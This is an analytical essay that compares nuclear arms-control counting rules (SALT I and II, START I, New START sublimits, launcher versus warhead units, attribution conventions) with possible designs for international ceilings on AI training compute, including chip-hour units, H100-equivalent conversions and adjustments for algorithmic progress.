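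SALT II limited each party to 2,250 vehicles in total, with three nested sublimits: 820 MIRVed launchers on land, 1,200 on land and at sea combined, and 1,320 when bombers with cruise missiles were included. A party that put the full 820 on land could have 380 more at sea and 120 cruise-missile bombers. Its remaining 930 vehicles had to be missiles without MIRVs or ordinary bombers. A party that preferred submarines could put all 1,200 MIRVed launchers at sea, but neither party could put more than 820 on land.

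Neither side was near these sublimits in 1979. The United States had 1,046 MIRVed launchers and the Soviet Union had 752, 608 of them on land. The sublimits restricted what each side could build next, while the total of 2,250 would have forced the Soviet Union to remove 254 vehicles.

A separate protocol also placed temporary bans on some weapons until the end of 1981, including a ban on deploying mobile ICBMs. In effect, these were sublimits of zero with an expiry date. They gave the negotiators time to settle how to treat these weapons in a later treaty.

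START I had sublimits on two kinds of land-based missile, for different reasons. It limited heavy ICBMs, the missiles American planners most feared, to 154, half the 308 that the Soviet Union had. Each counted as ten warheads, so the separate limit of 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs was equivalent. START I also limited mobile ICBMs to 1,100 warheads. Mobile ICBMs are harder to destroy than missiles in silos, which makes them less tempting targets, but they are also harder for satellites to count.

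A third sublimit, 4,900 warheads on all ballistic missiles, meant that a party could use its full 6,000 only if it put at least 1,100 on bombers. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack.

START II would have banned MIRVed ICBMs, and its failure ended this series of sublimits. Under Article I of the 2002 Moscow Treaty, each party "shall determine for itself the composition and structure" of its strategic forces within the limit on warheads. New START repeats the words "composition and structure". SALT II had also granted a right to choose the composition, but subject to the rest of the treaty, including the three sublimits. Besides its warhead limit, New START restricted the mix only through two other totals.

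The forces that the United States and Russia declared for 1 September 2022 were quite different under the same three ceilings.

| | United States | Russia | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed delivery vehicles | 659 | 540 | 700 |
| Warheads, as the treaty counts them | 1,420 | 1,549 | 1,550 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 759 | 800 |
| Warheads per deployed vehicle | 2.2 | 2.9 | |

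Russia had 119 fewer deployed vehicles than the United States and 129 more warheads. It could have deployed another 160 vehicles, but it was only one warhead below the limit, so it would have had to take warheads off other missiles to arm them. The United States was 130 warheads below the limit but could not add a launcher without first removing an old one.

### The objection that a total counts the wrong thing

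Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of arms control around 1960, attacked this approach in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (1985). He thought negotiators went wrong after 1972, when their interest moved from the character of weapons to their numbers. He cared about whether a weapon made either side more likely to strike first.

A ten-warhead missile in a silo gives its owner a reason to fire early, because the missile can attack several enemy silos at once and the enemy can destroy all ten warheads by hitting one silo. A submarine is hard to find, so its commander can wait. A ceiling on delivery vehicles counts the silo missile and the submarine missile as one each, and a party free to choose its mix may choose the silos.

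SALT II allowed more than enough Soviet land-based warheads to aim two at every American ICBM launcher. The Soviet Union could have kept its 308 heavy missiles with ten warheads each and filled the rest of its 820 permitted launchers for multiple-warhead ICBMs with RS-18 missiles, which it had tested with six. That makes 6,152 warheads. Aiming two at each of the 1,054 American launchers would have taken 2,108 of them, about a third.

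The usual response is to add sublimits, which set a lower cap on one kind of weapon based on a judgement about its character, as START I did for heavy missiles. But each sublimit needs a definition, which the other side has a reason to resist. At the end of SALT I, the American delegation recorded its regret that the Soviet side wouldn't agree on what counted as a heavy missile. It said the United States would treat as heavy any ICBM with a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light one then in service. The Soviet Union didn't accept this and went on to replace many of its light missiles with the much larger RS-18.

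SALT II defined heavy missiles by weight and regulated the character of missiles in detail. Article IV has fourteen paragraphs on what the parties could build, test and deploy. Each party could have one new type of ICBM. A missile was "new" if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from an existing type's, or if it had a different number of stages or type of fuel. Silos could grow by no more than 32 percent in volume. The negotiators did try to control the character of weapons, despite what Schelling's complaint might suggest, but this took far more text than setting the totals.

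Sublimits can also stop a party from changing its force for the better. The replacement rule of SALT I avoided this by allowing shifts only towards submarines, so nobody had to decide how many silos were too many.

New START had no sublimits, so it gives some evidence about what parties do with a free mix. The United States reduced its Minuteman III missiles to one warhead each, as START II would have required. Russia kept MIRVed missiles on land and developed a new heavy one, the Sarmat. The worry about concentration was therefore right about Russia but not about the United States.

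### One large training run or a hundred small ones

A training run of 10^27 operations uses the same compute as a hundred runs of 10^25. On chips that sustain 10^15 operations a second, either would take about 278 million chip-hours, so under a cap on total compute both would use up the same amount of the developer's allowance.

The results differ, as they did for the ten smaller runs in the previous section. According to ChinaTalk, each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute. The single large run has a hundred times the compute of any of the small ones, or two tenfold increases.

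If the danger lies mainly in the strongest model, large training runs are the counterpart of heavy missiles, and a total ceiling needs a sublimit on them. The sublimit could apply to each run. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run, a developer would need at least ten runs to use all of a yearly total of 10^27. The closest treaty rule is SALT II's maximum number of warheads for each type of missile. Alternatively, the sublimit could apply to all large runs together, so that, for example, no more than 3 × 10^26 of the year's 10^27 could go into runs above 10^26. That would allow one run of 3 × 10^26 or two of 1.5 × 10^26, and it works like SALT II's sublimit of 820 launchers.

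Developers could try to get round either form by training a model in stages and calling each stage a separate run. The rule would have to add up all the stages that lead to one model, and the developer would know more about those stages than the regulator. But with a total in place, a developer who disguised the stages successfully still couldn't use more than 10^27 operations in the year. The draft treaty mentioned earlier limits each run to 10^24 operations but sets no total, so it lacks this protection.

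A sublimit on large runs also has a drawback if the danger lies in the speed of research. A developer that can put only 10^26 into its largest run still has 9 × 10^26 for other work, which could build up the software overhang that Lifland warns about. In that case, a sublimit on research that AI systems carry out themselves would be more useful, and the rules would have to separate that work from ordinary engineering.

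Researchers don't agree on which of these dangers is greater, so it is hard to say which kind of compute should have the lower limit. The American negotiators of the 1980s had an easier choice because they broadly agreed about heavy missiles.

A one-way rule modelled on SALT I would require the parties to agree on less. A developer could move unused research hours to serving customers at any time, but couldn't move them back before the end of the year. Companies would probably dislike this, since they couldn't add research hours after an unexpected result, but it would stop them from assigning hours to customers and then taking them back for a burst of research late in the year.

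### Equal or proportional totals between rivals

A country regulating its own companies can limit each one to a share of the compute it already has, as the AI Futures Project proposes. This preserves the companies' current ranking, whereas rival countries are competing over their ranking.

ChinaTalk puts the compute of the top American laboratories at roughly 16 times that of the Chinese ones, a gap of four doublings. If the Chinese laboratories' current compute is one unit, different ceilings would have these effects.

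| Rule | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 16 | 1 | Four doublings |
| Both cut to half | 8 | 0.5 | Four doublings |
| Equal ceilings of 4 | 4 | 1, may grow to 4 | Two doublings, falling to none |
| Equal ceilings of 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the full American compute advantage is worth about 13 months of progress, before counting what Chinese developers learn from American models. If the four doublings in that advantage are worth the same amount, each is worth a little over three months. An American cut from 16 to 8, with no Chinese cut, would shorten the lead by about three months. An equal ceiling of 4 would shorten it by at least six months and leave China free to expand. An equal ceiling of 1 would require American laboratories to give up 94 percent of their compute.

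In their Lawfare essay *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. This rules out a permanent proportional ceiling, which keeps the ratio at 16 to 1 for as long as the agreement lasts (second row of the table). They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

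The history of SALT gives some support to their claim about China. The United States accepted lower missile numbers than the Soviet Union for five years, but Congress asked for equality in the next treaty, even though the United States was ahead in warheads and bombers. A country that is behind in most respects has less reason than the United States had to accept a lower number permanently.

Chinese comments on the American proposals suggest the same. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing AI called on democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". In the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes experts who think that American advocates and opponents of a slowdown both aim to contain China. A Brussels Times column, *The seemingly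 irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, adds the economic argument that China is building generating capacity much faster than the United States, so a ceiling now would stop it just as its advantages become clear. A government that expects to catch up loses more from a proportional ceiling than its present share suggests.

There is also no single figure for present holdings. Parrack estimates that the United States leads China nine to one nationally, while ChinaTalk estimates 16 to one for the leading laboratories. A baseline set by new production would be worse for China. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites estimates for 2026 of 6.89 million chips for the United States, counted in units of Nvidia's B300, and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. The ratio is at least 43 to one, though it compares a whole country with one Chinese company.

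Rented chips raise the same question that Semenov raised about allied submarines. According to ChinaTalk, roughly a fifth of China's compute is in data centres abroad, and the share is about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents, for the large clusters that can train the most advanced models. If those chips counted toward the total of the country where they are located, China would have a smaller baseline and get a smaller ceiling. If they counted toward China's total, the agreement would need a way to track them in countries that hadn't signed it. China would presumably want them counted when the ceilings were set but not afterwards.

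A compromise would start with unequal ceilings and bring them together on a fixed schedule. For example, the American ceiling might fall from 16 units to 8 and then to 4, while China's rose from 1 to 2 and then to 4. The arms talks took a similar course, from an unequal agreement with a five-year limit to equal totals. Equal totals were easier to reach because the two forces were already close. In 1979 the Soviet total was 10 percent larger than the American one, so an equal ceiling didn't require either side to give up much. If the United States had nine or 16 times as much compute as China, it would make nearly all the cuts, and in the early years China's ceiling might be higher than any total it could build or buy.

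Washington would therefore be making concessions in return for Chinese restraint that might matter only later. The threat of trade restrictions is meant to get Washington better terms by leaving China worse off without a deal. But China can make threats too. NDTV reports that it can restrict exports of rare earths, and quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says the American AI boom relies on many Chinese data-centre components.

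## Choosing the unit: launchers, warheads, chip-hours

Two parties have to choose what a ceiling counts before they can argue about its size, because the ceiling limits only what it counts. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, and both then put thousands more warheads on the launchers they had.

### Why the first treaties counted launchers

The Soviet Union usually refused on-site inspection, so SALT I needed a unit that each side could count from outside. According to Atomic Archive, intensive research had gone into ways of checking compliance without entering the other country. Silos suited this because they are large, fixed and visible to satellites. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

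A photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. When launchers are scarce, a party gets more out of each one by giving it a large missile with many warheads. This is also cheaper, since ten warheads on one missile share a single expensive guidance system instead of needing ten.

| | 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| US missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| US missile warheads | 5,002 | 7,896 |
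| Soviet missile launchers | 2,358 | 2,348 |
| Soviet warheads, including those on bombers | 2,550 | 6,700 |

The launcher figures come from the 1972 freeze and the 1979 exchange. The American warhead figures come from *Historical Statistics of the United States*, a reference work. The Soviet ones come from *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), a dataset from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

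The two warhead rows aren't comparable. The American row leaves out bombers and seems to include spares, because its 2,251 ICBM warheads for 1979 are about a hundred more than the ICBMs in service could carry. The Soviet row includes the weapons on 157 bombers, a number that stayed the same throughout. For each Soviet missile, Norris and Cochran generally assumed the most warheads it could carry or the treaty figure, though they doubted that every missile had a full load, so 6,700 is probably a little high. The Pentagon's estimate for 1 January 1980 was 6,000. On either figure, Soviet warheads more than doubled in seven years while the number of launchers hardly changed.

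The American increase looks smaller because it started earlier. The first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, went on alert in August 1970. In 1969 the United States had about 2,700 missile warheads on the same 1,710 launchers, so its warhead total nearly tripled in ten years.

In 1975 two lawyers, Firmage and Henry, calculated in *Vladivostok and Beyond* that the Vladivostok ceilings would let the Soviet Union go from 1,410 land-based warheads to 6,700 or more by 1985. By September 1990 it had 6,612 on 1,398 launchers, according to Moscow's Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT. It had the same number of launchers in 1979.

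### The Scowcroft Commission's case for counting warheads

In January 1983 Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, to study the future of American ICBMs. The immediate problem was where to put the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) blamed part of the difficulty on the unit that arms treaties used to set limits.

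Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads on 100 MX missiles in silos. An attacker who aims two warheads at each silo can destroy all of them with 200. If the same 1,000 warheads are on 1,000 single-warhead missiles, the attacker needs 2,000. Under a ceiling on launchers, the safer force uses up ten times as much of the limit as the vulnerable one, which gives both sides a reason to build the vulnerable one. Under a ceiling on warheads, both forces use the same amount.

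The Commission added that cutting launchers could make things worse, since each side would then have more warheads for every target on the other side. It wanted limits on "equal levels of warheads of roughly equivalent yield". It accepted that each side would want to design its own force, and thought simple totals would last longer than detailed rules. If the unit is warheads, a party can move to less vulnerable missiles without losing any of its allowance. This partly answers Schelling's complaint, made two years later, about negotiators who cared only about numbers.

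A critic writing at the time, in an article held by Harvard's Belfer Center, thought the Commission mainly wanted a political compromise on the MX. The Commission did recommend putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, the sort of target it wanted both sides to move away from. The argument about units does not depend on that recommendation. Reagan endorsed the report on 19 April 1983, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and START I later limited warheads as well as delivery vehicles.

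Warheads are much harder to count than silos. In September 2012, more than a year after New START took effect, the treaty's public data listed 449 deployed American ICBMs but not the number of warheads on them. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists could only estimate that there were between 450 and 500. The START I negotiators had avoided part of this problem by agreeing on how many warheads to count for each missile of a given type.

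A cap on the number of warheads also leaves their quality unrestricted. The Commission expected missiles to become more accurate, so a fixed number of warheads would threaten more silos each year.

### Five units for compute

For any unit of compute, it helps to ask what an outsider can measure and what a party could increase without raising the count.

| Unit | What an outsider can measure | What can grow under a fixed count |
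|---|---|---|
| Operations | Very little directly; an estimate from chips, hours and software | Capability per operation |
| Chip-hours in H100-equivalents | An upper limit, from the number of chips; the real figure needs the owner's logs | Capability per operation, and operations per hour from better software |
| Installed chips | A rough total, from sales | Hours of research per chip, and the speed of each chip |
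| Electrical power | A site's power supply | Work per watt |
| Money | Published accounts, where they exist | Work per dollar, as prices fall |

Installed chips are the closest match to silos because they are physical objects, few companies make them, and an outsider can estimate how many exist. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents, needing more than 10 gigawatts. Epoch worked from financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales figures are often unavailable, and its *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives a range for many of the entries. But a count of chips leaves the owner free to switch them from serving customers to research, much as a country could put more warheads in the same silos.

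Electrical power is easier to monitor at a single large site because the site needs a visible connection to the grid. To estimate a cluster's power, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for the other parts of the servers, then by the ratio of the whole site's power to the power of its computing equipment. In 2023 that ratio averaged 1.14 at specialised AI sites and 1.43 at American data centres generally.

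A power ceiling would limit computing capacity only loosely. A 100-megawatt site with a ratio of 1.43 can run about 55,000 H100s, while one with a ratio of 1.14 can run about 69,000, or 25 percent more. Replacing the chips with newer ones that do more work per watt would further increase the capacity available from the same power supply.

The legal thresholds are set in operations, which a developer can calculate for its own runs. To do the same, an outsider would need to know at least which chips the developer used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform and found that developers seldom disclose this, even for models that anyone can download.

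Spending works reasonably well as a trigger for obligations, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. But a spending ceiling would loosen whenever chips got cheaper. It would also treat rivals unequally if one paid more for the same chip, as Chinese companies probably would under American export controls.

Chip-hours in H100-equivalents come closest to measuring the research itself. An hour on a fast chip counts for more than an hour on a slow one, so a party can't escape the ceiling just by buying better hardware. The drawback, as with warheads, is that verification requires access, because only the owner's records show how many hours went to research.

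### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Developers run several generations of chip at once, so any total in chip-hours, such as the one in Dean and Larsen's disclosures, needs a conversion between chip types. The Institute for Progress notes that older chips have stayed in use for training leading models for about four years.

Nvidia rates the H100 and the H200, an upgraded H100 with faster memory, at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It rates the H200's successor, the B200, at about 2,250 trillion. On this basis, an H200 counts as 1 H100-equivalent and a B200 as 2.27.

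Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, gives different ratios. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100, 4.8 for the H200 and 8 for the B200. By this measure, an H200 counts as 1.43 H100s and a B200 as 2.39. Bandwidth matters most for inference, because a chip must repeatedly read the model from memory as it writes an answer.

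A regulator could instead time the same training job on each chip. The result would depend on the job and the software, so the last row of the table uses invented speeds of 1.1 and 2.

| Basis of conversion | One H200 | One B200 | 10,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations | 1.00 | 2.27 | 32,700 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.43 | 2.39 | 38,200 |
| Measured training speed (invented figures) | 1.10 | 2.00 | 31,000 |

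The same 20,000 chips can count as anywhere from 31,000 to 38,200 H100-equivalents, a spread of 23 percent. The choice of number format can matter even more. The B200 can also work with 4-bit numbers, at a peak of 9,000 trillion operations a second. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, and its fastest comparable rate is about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Comparing those two headline rates makes a B200 worth 4.5 H100s.

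The choice of unit would affect which chips people buy and design. If the rule counted peak operations, a developer that relied on inference for its research would choose H200s over H100s, because H200s would use the same allowance and read memory 43 percent faster. If it counted memory bandwidth, chip designers could avoid the external memory that the rule measured. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that some new chips are built around on-chip memory and that the usual bandwidth trend is a very poor guide to their performance.

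The parties could avoid this by counting each chip at the highest of its ratios. That would overcount some chips, but a developer couldn't gain by choosing hardware that was strong in whatever the rule left out. The parties would still have to update the list for every new chip, and each would know more about its own chips than about the other's.

### Better algorithms as the counterpart of MIRV

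Even with a perfect conversion, a cap on chip-hours would allow more capability each year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

The estimate in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, comes in two steps. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. On that scale GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then modelled a system's capability *C* in terms of the compute *F* used to train it:

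*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

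The yearly factor is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50 depending on the model family. Ho and colleagues got a central estimate of 9, with a range of 3 to 40, when they looked only at the models with the best algorithms at each date. Most of the spread comes from *k*, which they estimated from twelve models, and they are suspicious of the results from the newest family.

Suppose a developer's research compute is fixed for three years and its largest training run uses a constant share. At sixfold gains a year, that run would be equivalent by the end of the third year to one 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as large at the start. Capability would rise by about 0.9, which is most of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Leading models have been improving by 0.55 a year, or 1.65 over three years, with compute growing as well. Under a fixed cap, capability would therefore improve at a little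 more than half the present pace.

It would probably leave less than that, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Ho and colleagues measured the gains in years when the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year, by Epoch's count. With research compute frozen, developers could run fewer experiments than planned and would presumably find improvements more slowly. AI systems that did more of the research might counteract this slowdown.

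The comparison with MIRV has limits. Soviet warheads grew by about 15 percent a year between 1972 and 1979, far more slowly than sixfold. A missile can only lift so many warheads, and no similar limit on algorithms is known. Each side could watch the other's flight tests, and SALT II set the highest numbers tested as maximums. A better training method needs no public test, and a developer can keep it secret as long as its staff don't leak it.

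### A ceiling that falls on a schedule

The obvious reply is to lower the ceiling every year, which has precedents in arms control. START I reduced its warhead ceiling in three steps over seven years. A September 1983 letter to Scowcroft, held by the Reagan Library, had proposed an immediate ceiling on missile warheads followed by a "guaranteed annual build-down".

The table shows how much a year's allowance would be worth after three years, compared with today's, for three rates of algorithmic progress.

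| Efficiency gain per year | Fixed cap | Cap halved every year | Cap needed in year three to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27 times | 3.4 times | 3.7% of today's |
| 6-fold | 216 times | 27 times | 0.46% of today's |
| 9-fold | 729 times | 91 times | 0.14% of today's |

On the formula above, halving the cap every year would only slow the yearly gain in capability from about 0.30 to 0.18. Stopping the gain would take a sixfold cut each year. If the cap covered only research, this would be easier for developers to accept because they could sell the freed chip time to customers, whereas a country that gave up missiles had no other use for them. But three such cuts would leave a research budget of about half a percent of today's, which is close to a ban, and few developers would agree to that in advance based on an estimate that ranges from 1 to 50.

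A schedule fixed in advance will therefore cut too much or too little. The alternative is to make each cut depend on progress. Some proposals in Congress in 1983 did this, forcing reductions in warheads "as a price of modernization", according to the Scowcroft report. Under a similar rule for compute, a developer that adopted a method twice as efficient would give up some of its allowance. Developers would have a reason to hide their best methods, and an outsider would have to detect the improvement from the models themselves.

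Ho and colleagues tested something close to this with simulated data. Under realistic conditions, their scale detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. When the pace had not changed, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. That could be good enough to start a review of the schedule, but a party would have good grounds to dispute an automatic cut.

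## Attribution rules: how much each item is charged

Whatever unit a ceiling uses, the parties must also agree how much each item counts toward it. They can assign an agreed number to every item of the same type, as START I did, or count what each item actually carries at the time.

A Trident II missile, the main American submarine weapon, can carry eight warheads but usually has fewer. The other side can count it as eight just by knowing that a submarine has a tube for it, but counting the actual warheads requires someone to look at the missile with its nose off. Attributing a fixed number of warheads to each missile lets rivals limit warheads with little access to each other's bases, but the resulting total can be badly wrong. In 2009 the American total under START I was almost three times the number of warheads the United States had deployed.

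### One test counts for the whole type

Satellites couldn't show which silos fell under SALT II's sublimits on MIRVed missiles, so the negotiators counted launchers and missiles by type. The rules are in Article II of *SALT II* (1979), the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' copy of the treaty. If a party had tested a kind of launcher with a MIRVed missile, all its launchers of that kind counted as MIRVed, except those for tests and training. A missile type counted as MIRVed if it had flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, even if it had also flown with one. The three Soviet ICBMs on the treaty's list, the RS-16, RS-18 and RS-20, had flown both ways, so an RS-18 with a single warhead used as much of the sublimit as one with six.

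The parties counted every ICBM launcher at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, toward the MIRVed total, so nobody had to establish what a particular silo held. They also agreed that any launchers they built or converted later would look different from the outside depending on whether they were for MIRVed missiles.

This rule could err only by overcounting, provided that each side could observe the other's flight tests. It required no inspectors. But once a launcher counted against a party's sublimit, the party gained nothing by putting a single-warhead missile in it, so the rule encouraged parties to put MIRVs in every counted launcher.

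A rule that counts items by type also needs a way to exempt items now used for something else. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, although SALT II listed the type as a heavy bomber. It promised to give them "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that they couldn't do a bomber's work, within six months of the treaty's entry into force, which never happened.

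### START I's fixed numbers

SALT II's type rule determined whether a launcher counted as MIRVed, but START I limited warheads, so it needed a warhead number for each missile. Article III of the State Department's *START Treaty* contains the rules. For missiles already in service, the parties listed a number for each type in a memorandum. The number for a new type was the most warheads it had carried in a flight test.

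The negotiators tried to stop parties from using flight tests to get a low warhead count for a missile. A missile could simulate releasing a warhead without releasing one, so each such manoeuvre counted as a warhead. A party could also test a large missile with few warheads and add more later, so the treaty set a minimum count for most new types. The minimum was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. For example, if a new missile had a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and reentry vehicles of 150 kilograms, 40 percent of its throw-weight would be 800 kilograms, enough for 5.3 reentry vehicles. It would count as at least five warheads even if it had flown with only three.

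The rules counted bombers as fewer warheads than they could carry. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight, although the Arms Control Association puts the maximum load of a heavy bomber at 16 to 20. The counts of ten and eight applied only to the first 150 such American bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones. Each additional bomber counted as the number of cruise missiles it was equipped to carry. A nuclear bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead.

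This undercount was deliberate. Pifer (2010), a retired American diplomat then at the Brookings Institution, explains in *New START* that American negotiators had wanted lenient treatment for bombers for some 40 years, because bombers are slow, can be recalled and have to get through air defences. An attributed number can thus be an estimate of something nobody can see, or a weight that reflects how dangerous the parties think the item is. START I's ten warheads per bomber was partly an estimate and partly a weight, so it is hard to say how much of the undercount was an error.

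### Getting credit for warheads removed

When a treaty counts a fixed number of warheads for each missile of a given type, a party that takes warheads off a missile gets no credit for it. START I made a limited exception, letting each side lower its attributed numbers by a total of up to 1,250 warheads at any one time. The United States could do this for its Minuteman III ICBM and two other existing types, and the Soviet Union for its RSM-50 submarine missile and two others.

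Apart from the Minuteman III and the RSM-50's separate allowance, the treaty limited reductions in attributed warheads to 500 at any one time. No missile type other than the Minuteman III could have its attributed number reduced by more than four. A party couldn't keep ICBMs of the same type with different attributed numbers at one base, or submarine missiles of the same type with different attributed numbers at bases on the same ocean. If a party removed more than two warheads from a missile, or any from a Minuteman III, it had to destroy the warhead platform and fit a new one.

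Most of these conditions let outsiders predict the number. An inspector at an ICBM base needed to know one number for each missile type there, not one for every missile. Replacing the platform made the change slower to reverse. A party could still load its missiles unevenly, or move warheads around as its plans changed, but it would get no credit for the missing warheads. Pifer notes that the United States removed more warheads than the rules gave credit for, so the count stayed too high.

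### Why the American total was nearly three times too high

The table compares the numbers that START I attributed to American forces in January 2009 with estimates of what those forces carried. The first column comes from the State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated the missile loads for early 2011 in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*. The bomber figure comes from *New START treaty in numbers* (2010), a post on a website that tracks Russian nuclear forces.

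| American forces | Attributed warheads, January 2009 | Estimated real load |
|---|---|---|
| 550 ICBM launchers | 1,250 | About 500 |
| 96 Trident I launchers | 576 | 0 |
| 336 Trident II launchers | 2,688 | About 1,150 |
| 216 heavy bombers | 1,062 | About 500 |
| Total | 5,576 | About 2,150 |

The Trident II accounts for nearly half the gap. START I counted each tube as eight warheads, but the missiles carried about four. Two of the fourteen submarines were also usually in overhaul with no missiles aboard. The 96 Trident I launchers were on four submarines that the Navy had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles. According to the US State Department, those tubes could no longer hold a ballistic missile, but the treaty still counted them as deployed, with 576 warheads.

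By July 2009 the attributed total had risen to more than 5,900, according to Pifer, although the United States was removing warheads at the time. The likely cause is a change in how 50 empty Peacekeeper silos were counted. In January the official table listed 550 Minuteman III launchers and no Peacekeepers, while *New START treaty in numbers* lists 500 and 50 for July. If the empty silos went from counting as three warheads each to the Peacekeeper's ten, the total would rise by 350. There were also ten fewer bombers, each of which had counted as one warhead. Together these changes would bring the total to 5,916, just under the treaty's ceiling of 6,000.

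The number actually deployed was about 2,000. Pifer puts it at about 2,200. The State Department announced 2,126 for May 2009 (Kristensen 2009, *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate*) and 1,968 for 31 December (Kristensen 2010, *United States Moves Rapidly Toward New START Warhead Limit*). Both official figures include the weapons stored at bomber bases.

Russia's total was also too high, in its case because it included launchers that were not in service. A Russian colonel gave the July 2009 figures under START I as 811 launchers and 3,906 warheads. *Force reductions in 2009* (2009) left out launchers that were no longer in use and counted 631 launchers and 2,822 warheads. The official table counted 40 submarine tubes for the SS-N-20, a missile Russia had already retired, at ten warheads each, and 36 for the Bulava, which did not yet fly reliably, at six each. Those 76 tubes added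 616 warheads to the total. Kristensen concluded from the first New START figures that Russian missiles in service generally carried full loads, so the attributed number was about right for them.

The errors in the two totals therefore differed in size, enough to change which side appeared to be ahead. Under START I's rules, the United States had some 2,000 more warheads than Russia. By estimates of actual deployments, Russia had about 500 more, though part of its lead depends on how many bombs and cruise missiles it kept for its bombers, which outsiders could only guess.

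### New START's real count and its one exception

New START dropped the fixed number of warheads attributed to each type of missile and counted the reentry vehicles actually on the missiles, which inspectors could confirm on a sample. This suited the United States in particular, because the Navy put different numbers of warheads on different Trident IIs and wanted to keep doing so. A fixed number would have overcounted those warheads again.

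The new rule kept one simplification, counting a reentry vehicle with a conventional warhead the same as one with a nuclear warhead. Pifer points out that inspectors would otherwise have needed far more access to tell them apart. The United States had no firm plans for conventional reentry vehicles, so it gave up almost nothing by accepting this.

By agreement, each bomber still counted as one warhead. The practical reason, according to Pifer, was that neither side kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. American officials told Kristensen (2010) that they had wanted to count the real weapons but that Russia refused inspections of the storage bunkers at its bomber bases.

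Kristensen called the result a "fake" counting rule and estimated that it hid about 450 American warheads and 860 Russian ones. The table compares his estimates with the other counts of roughly the same forces.

| How the warheads are counted | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| START I attribution, July 2009 | More than 5,900 | 3,906 |
| Kristensen's estimate of the real number, early 2010 | 2,100 | 2,600 |
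| New START's rules applied to those forces, by his estimate | 1,650 | 1,740 |
| First official New START figures, 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 |

The Russian figure of 860 is probably an upper limit. *New START treaty in numbers* puts the capacity of Russia's 76 bombers at a little over 800 weapons, so Kristensen seems to have assumed full loads. He wrote only that there "may be" hundreds of weapons at the main base, Engels.

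The State Department's official figures for 2011, printed by Inside Defense, show the convention's effect. Russia's total of 1,537 warheads included 1,461 on missiles and 76 attributed to bombers by convention. The American total of 1,800 included 144 attributed to bombers. Kristensen estimated that fewer than half of those 144 bombers had a nuclear mission. The rest still had some nuclear equipment installed, so each used one warhead of the American allowance even though it would never carry a nuclear weapon. The rule therefore overcounted these aircraft and undercounted the bombers that did have nuclear weapons available.

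The rule also removed a reason for the United States to move bombs away from its bomber bases. Under the Moscow Treaty, the United States counted weapons stored at those bases, and in the years before 2010 it lowered its count by moving many of them to central storage. Under New START, the weapons at a base had no effect on the total. A base with 22 nuclear B-52s counted as 22 warheads, however many weapons were in its bunkers. Because New START had no sublimits, a party could use the room it saved on bombers to put more warheads on its missiles, which are faster.

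Kristensen asked why, if the number of warheads counted per bomber had to be arbitrary, the negotiators chose one instead of ten, as in START I, or twelve, a mid-range bomber load. Ellen Tauscher, the American under secretary for arms control, avoided the question at a briefing. Part of the reason may be that, at ten per bomber, Russia's first total would have been 2,221, far above the ceiling of 1,550. The parties would have had to set a higher ceiling, which would have looked like a smaller achievement, or take many more warheads off missiles.

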